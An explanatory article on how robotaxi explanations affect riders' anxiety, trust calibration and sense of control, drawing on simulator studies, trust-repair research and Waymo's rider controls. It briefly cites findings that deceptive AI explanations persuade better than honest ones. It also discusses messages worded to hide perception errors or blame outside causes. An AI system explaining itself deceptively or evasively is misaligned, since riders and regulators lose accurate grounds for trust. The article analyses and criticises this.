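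On every ride, a voice announced what the car had detected and gave reasons for its actions. On one ride, the wording was abstract. The voice called pedestrians "road users", anything from a bicycle to a car a "vehicle", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. The other two rides had specific wording, such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane." On one of these, the only error in 22 messages was calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 messages were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist or said that a green light was switched off.

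None of these errors affected the driving. The car kept to the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. The researchers created the errors by editing the messages, so no perception software had confused a pedestrian with a cyclist. The edited messages were much like the wrong reasons in Kaufman and colleagues' videos, differing mainly in what the researchers meant them to represent. Participants tended to blame the car's perception, and one felt anxious because the vehicle "did not correctly understand the environment".

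After each ride, participants answered three questions about anxiety, three about perceived safety and one about whether they had felt like taking control, all on seven-point scales. During the ride, they could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average per ride | Abstract wording | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
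|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Feeling of wanting to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with 12 errors than on the ride with one error (p = 0.01) or the abstract ride (p = 0.003). People also pressed the button significantly more often. They felt significantly less safe than on the ride with one error. The average difference in perceived safety from the abstract ride was almost as large but not significant, which is weak evidence that those two rides felt equally safe, since the study had only 39 people. People wanted to take control significantly more with 12 errors than with abstract wording, but not significantly more than with one error.

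Some wrong messages seem not to have bothered people. Eleven additional errors led to about three more button presses. Some participants may have missed errors, and others may have noticed them without feeling uneasy. One passenger found it slightly worrying to hear a pedestrian called a cyclist, but still felt safe in the vehicle.

An earlier version of *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) stated in its abstract that abstract explanations lowered feelings of safety. The published version drops this claim. The difference between the ride with abstract explanations and the ride with one error was 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, which is too small to need explaining.

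### What the eye tracker found

The headset also recorded where people looked. Omeiza and colleagues expected anxious passengers to look around differently, so they compared each person's gaze with that of a researcher who had taken the same rides while watching the lane ahead and the road users the messages mentioned. Anxiety was not significantly correlated with the distance between the two gaze points (−0.07) or the difference in eye-movement speed (0.10), so an operator could not have used either measure to detect an anxious passenger.

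The errors may still have affected where people looked. Averaged over each ride, the gap between participants' gaze and the researcher's was smallest when half the messages were wrong (3.20, against 4.37 with abstract wording and 7.66 with one error). The paper's discussion states the reverse, that the ride with 12 errors had the largest gaps. If the printed averages are right, wrong messages made people watch the road more closely. This fits a comment from one passenger, who had wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to because they needed to check that the vehicle was making the right decisions.

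In a driving simulator, Ye, Liu and Butz similarly found that a more reliable system raised people's trust but made them less aware of what was happening on the road. Extra vigilance is useful for someone who supervises the car, but a robotaxi rider has paid not to have to watch the road.

### Is the anxiety a cost or a correct response?

The anxiety had no benefit in the experiment, because the errors were harmless by design, the car drove safely, and passengers could not act on what they had learned. The anxiety was also not extreme. Its average was just below the midpoint of the scale even when half the messages were wrong, although a simulator with no real danger may well produce less anxiety than a street.

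In a real car, some of the same errors would matter. A planner has to predict where people will be a few seconds later, and in two seconds a pedestrian covers about three metres while a cyclist may cover ten. A car that confuses the two could leave too little room. The message about the traffic light is worse, because a car that drives through a green light after registering it as off has made the right decision by luck, and the same error might send it through a red light. Calling a car a van is unlikely to change anything.

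So it made sense for a passenger to become wary after the message about the light, but not to worry about the van. The averages can't separate these reactions because each average covers a whole ride. A breakdown of which messages made people press the button would help, but the published totals don't provide one.

A lower opinion of the car is useful after the ride, when the rider decides whether to book another one in heavy traffic, but fear during the ride is useful only if she can do something about it, such as ask the car to pull over. Omeiza and colleagues note that anxiety rose between the two specific rides without a significant rise in the wish to take control, and suggest that passengers may tolerate errors better than theory predicts. But that wish did rise, from 3.31 to 3.87, and seven people mentioned it in their comments after the ride with 12 errors, compared with two after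 the ride with one error. The difference might well have been significant in a larger sample.

### Should an operator keep its messages vague?

An operator could read these results as a reason to avoid specific messages. If a car refers only to "road users", its messages won't reveal when it has confused pedestrians with cyclists. One participant felt less anxious on the abstract ride because the general terms were always correct and gave the impression that the car understood its surroundings better.

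The averages are much weaker evidence for using abstract messages. Abstract messages left riders about as anxious as specific messages that contained one error (2.81 against 2.79). They reduced anxiety only in comparison with a car that was wrong half the time. An operator with good perception software therefore has almost nothing to gain from vague messages, and an operator with very poor software would be using them to hide a serious problem from the people at risk.

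Vague messages also cause problems. Six participants found the abstract explanations unintelligible, five found them vague and seven complained about their timing. One wanted to be told whether the traffic light was red or green, rather than just that there was a "traffic sign". Apollo Go's riders had the same complaint about the announcement that traffic was "a bit complex".

Still, a general term isn't always concealment. If the cameras show half a figure behind a parked van, "stopping for someone ahead" is more accurate than a guess between a pedestrian and a cyclist. The rider learns why the car stopped, and the explanation leaves out a detail the software doesn't have. The wording becomes evasive when the software has identified the detail with high confidence, the detail would help the rider, and the operator leaves it out so that nobody can check it.

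The number of messages matters as well as their wording. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a ride with 22 messages is

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

With only four or five messages, about as many as the passengers in *TimelyTale* wanted in half an hour, the chance of at least one error is roughly 20%. If more general wording cut the error rate to 0.5% per message, that chance would be only 10% even with 22 messages. An operator can honestly reduce errors by explaining fewer things and naming only what the software can reliably distinguish.

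Another option is to show riders the software's confidence and limitations, as Omeiza and colleagues recommend. The evidence on whether people like this is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes one study in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased trust, and another, by Helldin and co-workers, in which abstract bars reduced it. People in Helldin's study also took control sooner, which could be good for a driver who has to supervise the car, despite the lower trust.

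The operator should keep the specific labels in its records for engineers and crash investigators, whatever riders hear. Omeiza and colleagues argue for systems that give different people different amounts of detail, which would let an operator leave trivial errors out of riders' explanations but still record them. But the operator also decides which errors are trivial, so a regulator could check those decisions by comparing a sample of the logs with what riders heard.

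Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a company that can't be confident its explanations are accurate should perhaps not provide any. This is a sensible precaution, but neither their study nor the Oxford one tested the same drives without explanations, so it is unclear how many wrong messages it takes before riders would be better off with none. Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated.

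### Repairing trust after an error

Researchers who study robots call an attempt to win back trust after a failure "trust repair". *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as its usual forms. A robotaxi that had called a pedestrian a cyclist could apologise, insist that it had been right, explain that low sun had impaired its camera's view, or promise to do better.

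Experiments on these strategies have given mixed results, and Pak and Rovira (2023) developed a theory to explain why in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*. Denial looks like a poor choice, especially in a car, where the rider can see the pedestrian. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which a robot accepted the blame did better than denials, and in some conditions a denial was worse than no repair at all.

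*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen with a robot that helped people navigate, in which the most effective explanation for the robot's failure was one that blamed an external cause. A company that chose its messages purely by their effect on trust would therefore blame an external cause, such as the sun, whenever it could. That explanation would be honest only if the software had detected that the sun was responsible, and software that can't identify the cause of a stop is unlikely to identify the cause of its own mistake.

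Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. In an experiment with 240 people described by the World Economic Forum (2023), none of the four strategies fully restored trust after a robot had made three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* points out that when failures follow one another quickly, trust may not have time to recover between them. *WSM-Aware HRI* notes that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that had only apologised. A robotaxi can't safely promise to recognise the next pedestrian, because the fault may remain until engineers release new software, and the same rider could meet it again in a different car the next day.

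The timing of an attempt to repair trust may also matter. In *When Robots Say No*, a robot explained itself during a failure, and people's trust recovered more than it did without an explanation. The paper also cites an experiment with a simulated emergency, in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after its failure rather than during it. But following a robot that has just failed isn't obviously a good decision, so the number of people who follow it is a doubtful measure of success.

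A robotaxi's quickest way to repair a wrong explanation would be to correct it. If the perception software first identifies a half-hidden figure as a cyclist and a second later recognises a pedestrian, the screen can change the label. A spoken message is harder to take back. Correcting it out loud would interrupt a sighted rider over a detail she may not have noticed, but a blind rider has no other way to learn of the mistake. The car also can't correct errors that it never detects.

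Warning people in advance may work better than apologising afterwards. Kraus et al. found that drivers' trust in a highly automated car dropped after takeovers and malfunctions, then recovered as they drove on without errors. Trust did not drop when people had received clear information about the system beforehand. A robotaxi company could similarly tell new riders that its messages sometimes name the wrong kind of road user, but that the car brakes for all of them. The claim about braking would have to be true, and the effect of such a warning is untested. Participants in the Kraus study were told about the limits of the car's driving rather than its explanations, and they could take over the steering.

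Most repair research concerns robots that failed at a task, whereas a car that makes a good stop but gives the wrong reason for it has failed at explaining. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that a wrong explanation and a failed manoeuvre affect different expectations, and proposes varying the quality of a car's driving and of its advice separately to see how each affects opinions of the other. Kaufman and colleagues varied only the explanations. A car that drives badly but explains itself well may be more dangerous, because a good conversation after a driving failure could make people accept the car again before its driving has improved. For this reason, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* recommends judging repairs by what people later rely on the car to do, as well as by how they feel at the time. A rider who gets a gracious apology after her car nearly hits a cyclist may rate the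 company highly and book the same trip for the next evening, even though the car is no better at detecting cyclists.

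## Does transparency make trust match the car's reliability?

Higher trust is a good result only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Most studies of explanations for riders measure how much trust rises, which isn't enough to tell whether that trust is justified.

Suppose a robotaxi makes 100 unusual manoeuvres, such as sudden stops and late lane changes, and five of them are faulty. After each one, a rider rates from 0 to 100 how comfortable she is relying on the car. Assume that a rating of 95 means she thinks there is a 95% chance the car acted correctly, so that her ratings can be compared with its performance. Without explanations, she rates every manoeuvre 95, which matches the car's average performance but doesn't distinguish the five faulty manoeuvres from the rest.

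One explanation is a soothing sentence that raises her rating by four points every time. Another states what the car was reacting to. It leaves her rating unchanged for the 95 sound manoeuvres, but in the five faulty ones the stated cause plainly doesn't match the street, and her rating drops to 15. A standard measure for forecasts, the Brier score, can compare the two:

error = average of (p − o)²

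Here p is her rating as a fraction, and o is 1 if the manoeuvre was sound and 0 if it was faulty. A lower score is better.

| Explanation | Rating, 95 sound manoeuvres | Rating, 5 faulty manoeuvres | Average rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0.0475 |
| Soothing sentence | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0.0491 |
| Statement of the cause | 95 | 15 | 91 | 0.0035 |

A company that looked only at average ratings would choose the soothing sentence, which makes calibration slightly worse. Stating the cause gets the lowest average rating but removes more than 90% of the calibration error.

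Raising everyone's comfort can help when riders start out too nervous, as surveys suggest many do. If the rider had started at 60 out of nervousness, a sentence that raised her rating to 70 every time would cut the error from 0.17 to 0.11. But the same sentence would raise her ratings just as much in a car that got half its manoeuvres wrong.

When a car explains why it is acting, the rider can notice a fault that the car hasn't detected, as when it announces "stopping for vehicle ahead" on an empty street. This benefit depends on the explanation giving the car's actual reason and on the rider being able to check it.

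### How to measure calibration

The most direct test is to vary how reliable the car is and see whether trust changes with it. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over from an automated car. The system's accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70%. One group started out trusting it too much and the other too little. In both groups, the trust people reported quickly adjusted to the accuracy they saw. Their behaviour still depended partly on how much they had trusted the system at the start, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated how well their trust matched its accuracy.

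People can learn from experience how reliable a system is if it makes mistakes often. But a robotaxi rider may take dozens of trips without seeing a serious error, so she learns little from them about how the car handles rare situations.

Researchers can also count how often people intervene. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as an action, not a feeling. In a simulator with a brake pedal, a group that braked during four of five faulty manoeuvres and three of 95 sound ones would be well calibrated, whatever trust its members reported afterwards. Both counts are necessary because someone who always brakes also catches every fault. Kaufman and colleagues asked people whether they would take control, but the car drove correctly in every scene the researchers analysed, so participants had no faulty driving to catch.

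Researchers can also ask people to predict what the car will do next, as in the online studies of CW-Net. Such a test can show a benefit that a trust questionnaire misses. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Omeiza and co-workers in which explanations of causes helped people predict the car's actions without directly increasing their trust.

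*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* treats reported trust, willingness to hand over a task, actual use and understanding of the system's limits as separate things. Most rider studies measure only reported trust, for practical reasons. Riders have no pedals, so researchers can't count takeovers. Making a car drive badly on a public road would be dangerous, and the hidden human drivers in Wizard of Oz studies are there to drive well. A questionnaire is easy to run and works in any setting. But a single score at the end of a ride combines the sound manoeuvres with the faulty ones, as the average in the table does. If there were no faulty manoeuvres, even a perfect score can't show that trust would have fallen in response to one.

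### Estimating trust during the ride

More frequent measurements would at least show when trust changes. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded 31 people aged 18 to 66 during two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes in a stationary simulator. The console prompted them 17 times to rate their trust from 1 to 10, after driving events and some uneventful stretches. They also held a lever throughout and squeezed it harder as they became less comfortable. A sensor measured their heart rate, and a camera with face-tracking software estimated where they were looking and the emotion on their face.

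Bhalla and colleagues then trained several kinds of program to estimate trust and comfort from the bodily signals. Collections of decision trees were among the best at estimating trust. If this worked reliably in a real car, an operator could find out which manoeuvres alarmed riders without interrupting them.

But the signals are hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues themselves note that the signals vary a great deal between people. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, found no significant relationship between heart rate and reported trust in a driving experiment, and Omeiza could not identify anxious passengers with an eye tracker either.

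Measuring calibration requires a record of how well the car was driving as well as an accurate estimate of trust. The events in TRUCE-AV include a pedestrian crossing, wildlife, a broken-down lorry and heavy rain with fog, but none is described as a mistake by the car. Two of the events are podcasts, one funny and one sad. If someone's trust falls during the sad podcast, a program may detect the fall correctly, but the fall has nothing to do with the car's reliability.

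Bhalla and colleagues hope that future cars will adapt to their occupants' trust and comfort. That could be useful if the car slowed down for a nervous rider, but it could go badly wrong if the rider had good reason to be alarmed. If her pulse jumped because the car had drifted towards a lorry, a system designed to restore her trust would still play something calming.

### Displays of uncertainty

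A more direct approach is to tell people when the car is likely to be less reliable. In 2013, Helldin and co-workers tested a set of bars on the instrument panel that showed the car's reliability in seven steps. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less but took over sooner than drivers who didn't. According to Kunze and colleagues, they also spent longer looking away from the road. The display failed if judged only by a trust score, but it seems to have helped drivers judge when they could safely look away.

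Kunze and colleagues tested a display with a simulated heartbeat. Their 34 participants sat in a mock-up Land Rover while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes. They searched for shapes on a tablet, a stand-in for what people do when they aren't driving. Visibility varied between about 90 metres and one kilometre as fog came and went. One group saw a heart on the instrument panel that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog. At several points, the researchers asked everyone to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely.

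Only the group with the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened. They also looked at the road more and did less on the tablet. At the end, in thick fog, the car asked drivers to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. At their closest, drivers in the heartbeat group were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the advantage probably came from knowing what was around them.

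This is some of the clearest evidence that transparency can make trust follow conditions, but the trust followed the display. The car kept the same speed and overtook normally in every kind of fog until its single failure, so the experiment never established how much less reliable the car was when the display showed 110 beats a minute than when it showed 80. If the heart had raced on sunny days and slowed in fog, people's trust might have followed that too. Everyone also met the fog in the same order, with the worst near the end. Trust tends to grow during a first drive, so in the group without the display, that growth could have hidden some loss of trust caused by the fog.

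People who had the display also reported working harder, solved fewer search tasks even in clear air, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at it. An extra second may justify that effort for a driver who must be ready to steer. A rider who looked at it as often would spend about two and a half minutes of a 20-minute trip doing so, and would have no steering wheel to use when the heart on the display started racing.

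Other displays have had mixed effects. According to Jansen and colleagues, Peintner and co-workers found that showing uncertainty as bars or percentages reduced trust and made people take longer to interact with the system. Beller and co-workers found that a symbol with human features raised trust. Jansen and colleagues suspect that Helldin's bars lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. A driver who sees four bars out of seven can't tell whether the problem is the fog, the lane markings or the car. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) found in video studies of 280 and 238 people that colour was the best way to show that the car was unsure where other road users would go.

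Jansen and colleagues showed uncertainty in the scene itself, using an overlay on videos of real drives. Fifty participants watched the videos twice a day for three days, as if commuting. The overlay coloured vehicles blue and people on foot or on bicycles red, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross. Real neural networks produced the overlay, so it contained real mistakes, such as cyclists labelled as pedestrians and icons in the wrong place. Some participants noticed the inconsistencies, but trust and perceived safety still rose over the three days, although the software had presumably not improved. The added trust may have been justified if participants had underestimated the software at first, but the study has no measure of reliability that could show whether they had.

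How much mental effort a display takes depends on what it shows. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* describes an experiment in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users added to people's mental load. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, cite another experiment in which trust was highest when the car explained what a detected object meant for its behaviour, although this also took more mental effort. They argue that an explanation is redundant for someone who has already seen a pedestrian but may be critical for someone who hasn't. Adapting explanations to what each rider has seen would require the car to track where people look.

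### Warnings before the drive

Transparency can also come before the trip, when people have time to take it in. In the second of two simulator experiments by Kraus et al., specific advance information kept trust steady. Some of the 47 participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then signal, slow down and stop at the roadside. They also went through one such stop in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode.

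When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale among people who hadn't been told the details of the fault beforehand, and from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had. The groups had 11 and 12 members, so the comparison is fragile, and it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice stop. Learning about the fault beforehand had not significantly lowered people's initial trust (5.19, compared with 5.33 for those who knew less), which is relevant to operators who fear that honesty about limitations will scare customers away.

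A steady score is less clearly a sign of calibration. If people had already allowed for a fault they expected, it shouldn't change their opinion much. But the people who expected the fault began with about as much trust as everyone else, which suggests that they hadn't allowed for it.

The recovery in trust afterwards raises the same doubt. In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust by the end of the main drive was 5.99 in the group whose car had malfunctioned and 5.72 in the group whose car had not, a difference that could easily be chance. A car that breaks down once in 23 miles is much less reliable than one that doesn't, but this one had stopped safely, and people may have sensibly concluded that it would do so again. A single trust score can't show whether they trusted the car not to crash, which would be reasonable, or to get them to the airport, which would not.

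### Explanations that people accept without checking

Designers long worried mainly that people would refuse to use new technology, but *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes how researchers have since had to deal with excessive trust as well. Such trust can be fatal in partly automated cars. Kunze and colleagues based the stopped vehicle in their study on real crashes in which the automation had failed to deal with such a vehicle. They explain that the problem gets worse as automation improves, because people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere and are then less likely to be watching when it fails. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Liu and co-workers that links overtrust to the mistaken belief that fully automated cars are already on sale.

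Explanations can add to overtrust even when they are uninformative. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even if the reason conveyed no information. Psychologists call such reasons placebic. An example in a car would be "slowing down because the situation requires it".

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested explanations in a program that recommends food. They divided 30 people into three groups, who received a real explanation, a placebic (empty) one or none. They report that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With around ten people in each group, they could have missed a sizeable difference, so the result is only a warning, but it applies to every study that found an explanation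 raised trust without comparing it with an empty message.

People accept empty reasons only in some situations. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to, and will accept a poor excuse for a small inconvenience. Apollo Go's announcement that traffic is "a bit complex" may therefore be enough for a gentle slowdown, but not for a twenty-minute wait.

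An explanation with content can mislead more effectively than an empty one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of explanations as a general sign that the system was competent, rather than judging each explanation on its merits. It also cites a study of brain imaging in which people deferred to fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 even when its recommendations were wrong. The non-experts in Cabitza's study behaved similarly. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title.

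None of these experiments took place in a car, where a sighted rider who is watching the road can catch many false explanations.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments on AI advice in which explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A rider can check "Stopping for a red light" just by looking up. "Slowing because the cyclist may turn left" is harder to check, because it depends on a prediction about something that may never happen.

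Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of letting people verify a car's information, using a driving simulator and 28 participants. Those who could check what the car told them trusted it more, felt less in conflict with it and rejected its plan to overtake less often. This supports giving riders messages they can check, but fewer rejections are an improvement only if the overtaking was safe. To show that trust matched the car's reliability, the researchers would also need to test unsafe manoeuvres, which people should reject more often when they can check the information.

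Tatasciore et al. (2024) came closer to such a test, using an automated decision aid. When the aid showed more about its reasoning, people used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and felt their workload was lower. They also trusted it more, and since they were better at telling good advice from bad, the extra trust was probably deserved. Showing the aid's confidence made no overall difference. When confidence was low, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

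Explanations can also push trust too low. In a study of software agents, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who received full explanations trusted a trustworthy system less than people who received none did. Contrastive explanations, which tell someone why the system did one thing and not another, did better. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that people may underestimate a system's accuracy if its explanations mean little to them. The message "Sensor lost" on a robotaxi's dashboard could well have this effect.

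*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* reports that overreliance also falls when people have to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. These methods suit a radiologist, or perhaps a remote employee helping a stuck robotaxi. Passengers would soon be annoyed by a car that asked them to guess why it had stopped before telling them.

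### What can riders do with calibrated trust?

A driver with calibrated trust knows when to take the wheel. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* contrasts tools that people consult case by case with tasks they delegate, such as automated driving, where they have to decide whether to trust the system as a whole. A robotaxi rider makes most of that decision before she gets in, though she can still call for help or ask the car to stop once she is inside.

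Those choices need information about the particular moment. Suppose that leaving a real fault unreported is nine times as bad as stopping the trip for nothing. If p is the chance of a fault, stopping makes sense when

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 10%. In the example with 100 manoeuvres, a rider without explanations puts p at 5% each time and never asks the car to stop. After the soothing sentence, she puts it at 1% and does the same. With a statement of the cause, she puts it at 85% for the five faulty manoeuvres and stops the trip each time, without stopping it for any of the other 95. So the soothing sentence changes her comfort but none of her decisions.

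Real riders will do worse than this. Many faults are over before anyone can react, and asking the car to stop is useful only if the fault is likely to last or return, as when the car keeps drifting out of its lane. A needless stop can also slow traffic or leave the car in an awkward place. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, treats unnecessary interventions as the main risk from people in a fully automated car. In its virtual-reality experiment with 36 people, the trust they reported did not correlate significantly with how often they pressed the buttons. This is another reason to measure what riders do as well as how they feel.

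A rider needs less reason to call for help, because an unnecessary call takes a minute of her time and costs the company a little money. An explanation could be most useful here if it included what the car had failed to identify. A message such as "Stopped, cause unclear" would lower her trust at the right moment and give her a good reason to press the phone icon.

### Safety records as an alternative

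Some people would argue that explaining a car's decisions during the trip is the wrong kind of transparency. A rider's most important decision is whether to ride at all, and it depends mainly on how often the cars crash. The explanations give riders almost no information about that. A car could explain every stop faithfully and still crash twice as often as a taxi.

Riders can't work out the crash rate from their own trips either. If someone has taken n trips without a crash, the highest crash rate per trip that is still reasonably compatible with her experience, at the usual 95% level, is about

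3 / n

After 100 uneventful trips, a rider can rule out only serious-crash rates above 3%, which would be appallingly high. If the true rate were one in 100,000 trips (an invented figure), she would need about 300,000 trips without a serious crash to show that the rate was no higher. Apollo Go had provided 17 million trips. An operator's records therefore contain evidence that a rider could not gather in a lifetime or get from a rear-seat screen that shows objects such as traffic cones.

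A published record would also help people who won't get in the car and so never receive its commentary. For someone who is much too nervous, a credible crash rate could raise her trust, as the soothing sentence did for the rider who started at 60, but only if the cars were safe.

A car's safety record has to be credible. Companies can define crashes narrowly, or compare their cars on quiet, dry streets with human drivers on all roads in all weather. New software can also make a car safer or less safe than last year's figures suggest. The crash reports that American companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration provide some outside check, but a list of crashes means little to a rider without the distance driven and a fair comparison with human drivers.

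Even an excellent record is an average. In the example with 100 manoeuvres, the rider would learn from it that the car is right 95% of the time, which she already believed in the row without explanations, but not which five manoeuvres are faulty. A company could partly address this by publishing separate figures for rain, darkness and roadworks, and showing her the relevant one when she books. If she is deciding whether to take a robotaxi home through fog, the crash rate in fog is more useful than anything the car could tell her on the way. But if the car then stops on a bridge for no visible reason, she can't tell from the crash rate whether to call for help.

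## Can an explanation make up for having no control?

Riders can get an explanation of why a robotaxi is braking, but they can't work the brakes themselves. People accept more risk when they feel in control of it. In a 1999 study by Horswill and McKenna, people watched driving videos and imagined themselves either at the wheel or in the passenger seat. Those who imagined driving chose higher speeds. A robotaxi that drove exactly as its rider does might therefore feel too fast to her.

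People also overrate their own driving. When Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden in 1981 to compare their driving skill with that of others in their group, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the top half. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people therefore judge new technology against an idealised version of themselves. Suppose an average driver has 1.0 crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has 0.6 (both figures are invented). An average driver who believes her own rate is 0.5 will think the robotaxi crashes 20% more often than she does, when it actually crashes 40% less often. Explaining each stop won't correct that mistake, because it comes from her misjudging her own driving.

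Neither study shows why being a passenger is uncomfortable. A passenger can't control the car and, unlike a driver, doesn't know in advance when it will brake. Horswill and McKenna's comparison didn't separate these two differences. Explanations could relieve much of the discomfort if surprise causes most of it, but they would achieve little if the main cause is helplessness.

### Knowing, influencing and ending

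A rider may not know what the car will do next, may be unable to influence it, or may be unable to end the trip. These problems can occur separately. An airline passenger who hears the captain announce turbulence knows what is coming but can't change it or get off. A bus passenger can ring the bell and leave at the next stop, but can't choose the speed or the route. In an ordinary taxi, a passenger can usually ask what is happening, request a different route and tell the driver to stop.

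An explanation can help a rider make better use of any controls she has, but it doesn't give her control. If she learns that a fallen tree is blocking the road, she can decide whether to wait, change her destination or walk. If she can't change the destination or get out, she only learns why she is stuck.

### What riders can do in a Waymo

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the filing that contains its passenger safety plan, describes the controls available during a trip.

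| Control | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| "Pull over" | The car looks for a safe place to stop so that the rider can get out early | Waymo gives no maximum time |
| New destination or drop-off point | Changes where the car is going | The rider doesn't control the speed or steering |
| "Pull ahead" | On arrival, moves the car to the next suitable stopping place | The rider can accept or reject the proposed place |
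| Rider Support | Connects the rider to an agent with live information about the trip | Agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds |
| Emergency call | Dials 911 from the app | Help still has to reach the car |

Riders can press "Pull over" on the car's screen or in the phone app. The screen and speakers then confirm the request and show and announce that the car is looking for a safe spot. The rider can still cancel. The button does not work as an emergency brake, because the software takes account of parking laws, free space at the kerb, other road users and likely congestion when ending the trip.

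How long a rider waits for the car to stop depends on the road. At 30 km/h, a car reaches a free space 100 metres ahead in 12 seconds. On a freeway at 65 miles per hour, it needs nearly two minutes to reach an exit two miles away. A rider who expects an immediate stop could easily think the button is broken. It is therefore important to tell the rider that the car is looking for a safe spot, and an estimate of the time or distance would improve that message.

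Riders in Waymo's Ojai can also ask the Gemini assistant aloud to pull over. A spoken command can go wrong, though, as shown by the instructions Wong found for a version Waymo had not released. They listed "stop" among the phrases for ending the conversation, and the approved reply told the rider how to close the assistant. Another rule directed riders who asked "can you stop here?" to the pull-over button, but a frightened rider is more likely to just shout "stop".

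Calling Rider Support doesn't get a human to drive the car either. An agent can end the trip so that the car pulls over, but Waymo lets specialist staff move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as getting it from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only at very low speed over a very short distance.

California requires some of this support. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's plan in August, lists the minimum contents of such plans. An operator must explain how passengers can leave the car safely and contact the company during the ride, and how it will make sure they get a timely and complete response. The list doesn't specifically mention a way for passengers to stop the car.

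### When the controls were not enough

In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding back to San Francisco along Highway 101 when his Waymo entered a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he told reporters, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car. Slade could already see the roadworks, so a message about them would have given him no new information. He needed the car to stop, but stopping immediately there could have endangered him and the workers.

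A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off many traffic lights and caused the opposite problem, cars that would not move. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m., requests came in faster than usual and staff took longer to answer, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

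Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January the company was still saying little about how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, at most 63 cases. Waymo says the 1,593 stops may include ordinary waits in traffic.

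The regulator had also asked whether there were passengers in the stopped cars and how they got out. Waymo described its general procedures but didn't say how many passengers there were. If a car can't continue, the company advises riders to stay in their seats with their seat belts on, but lets them decide whether to leave. Support staff contact riders when the software detects an interruption.

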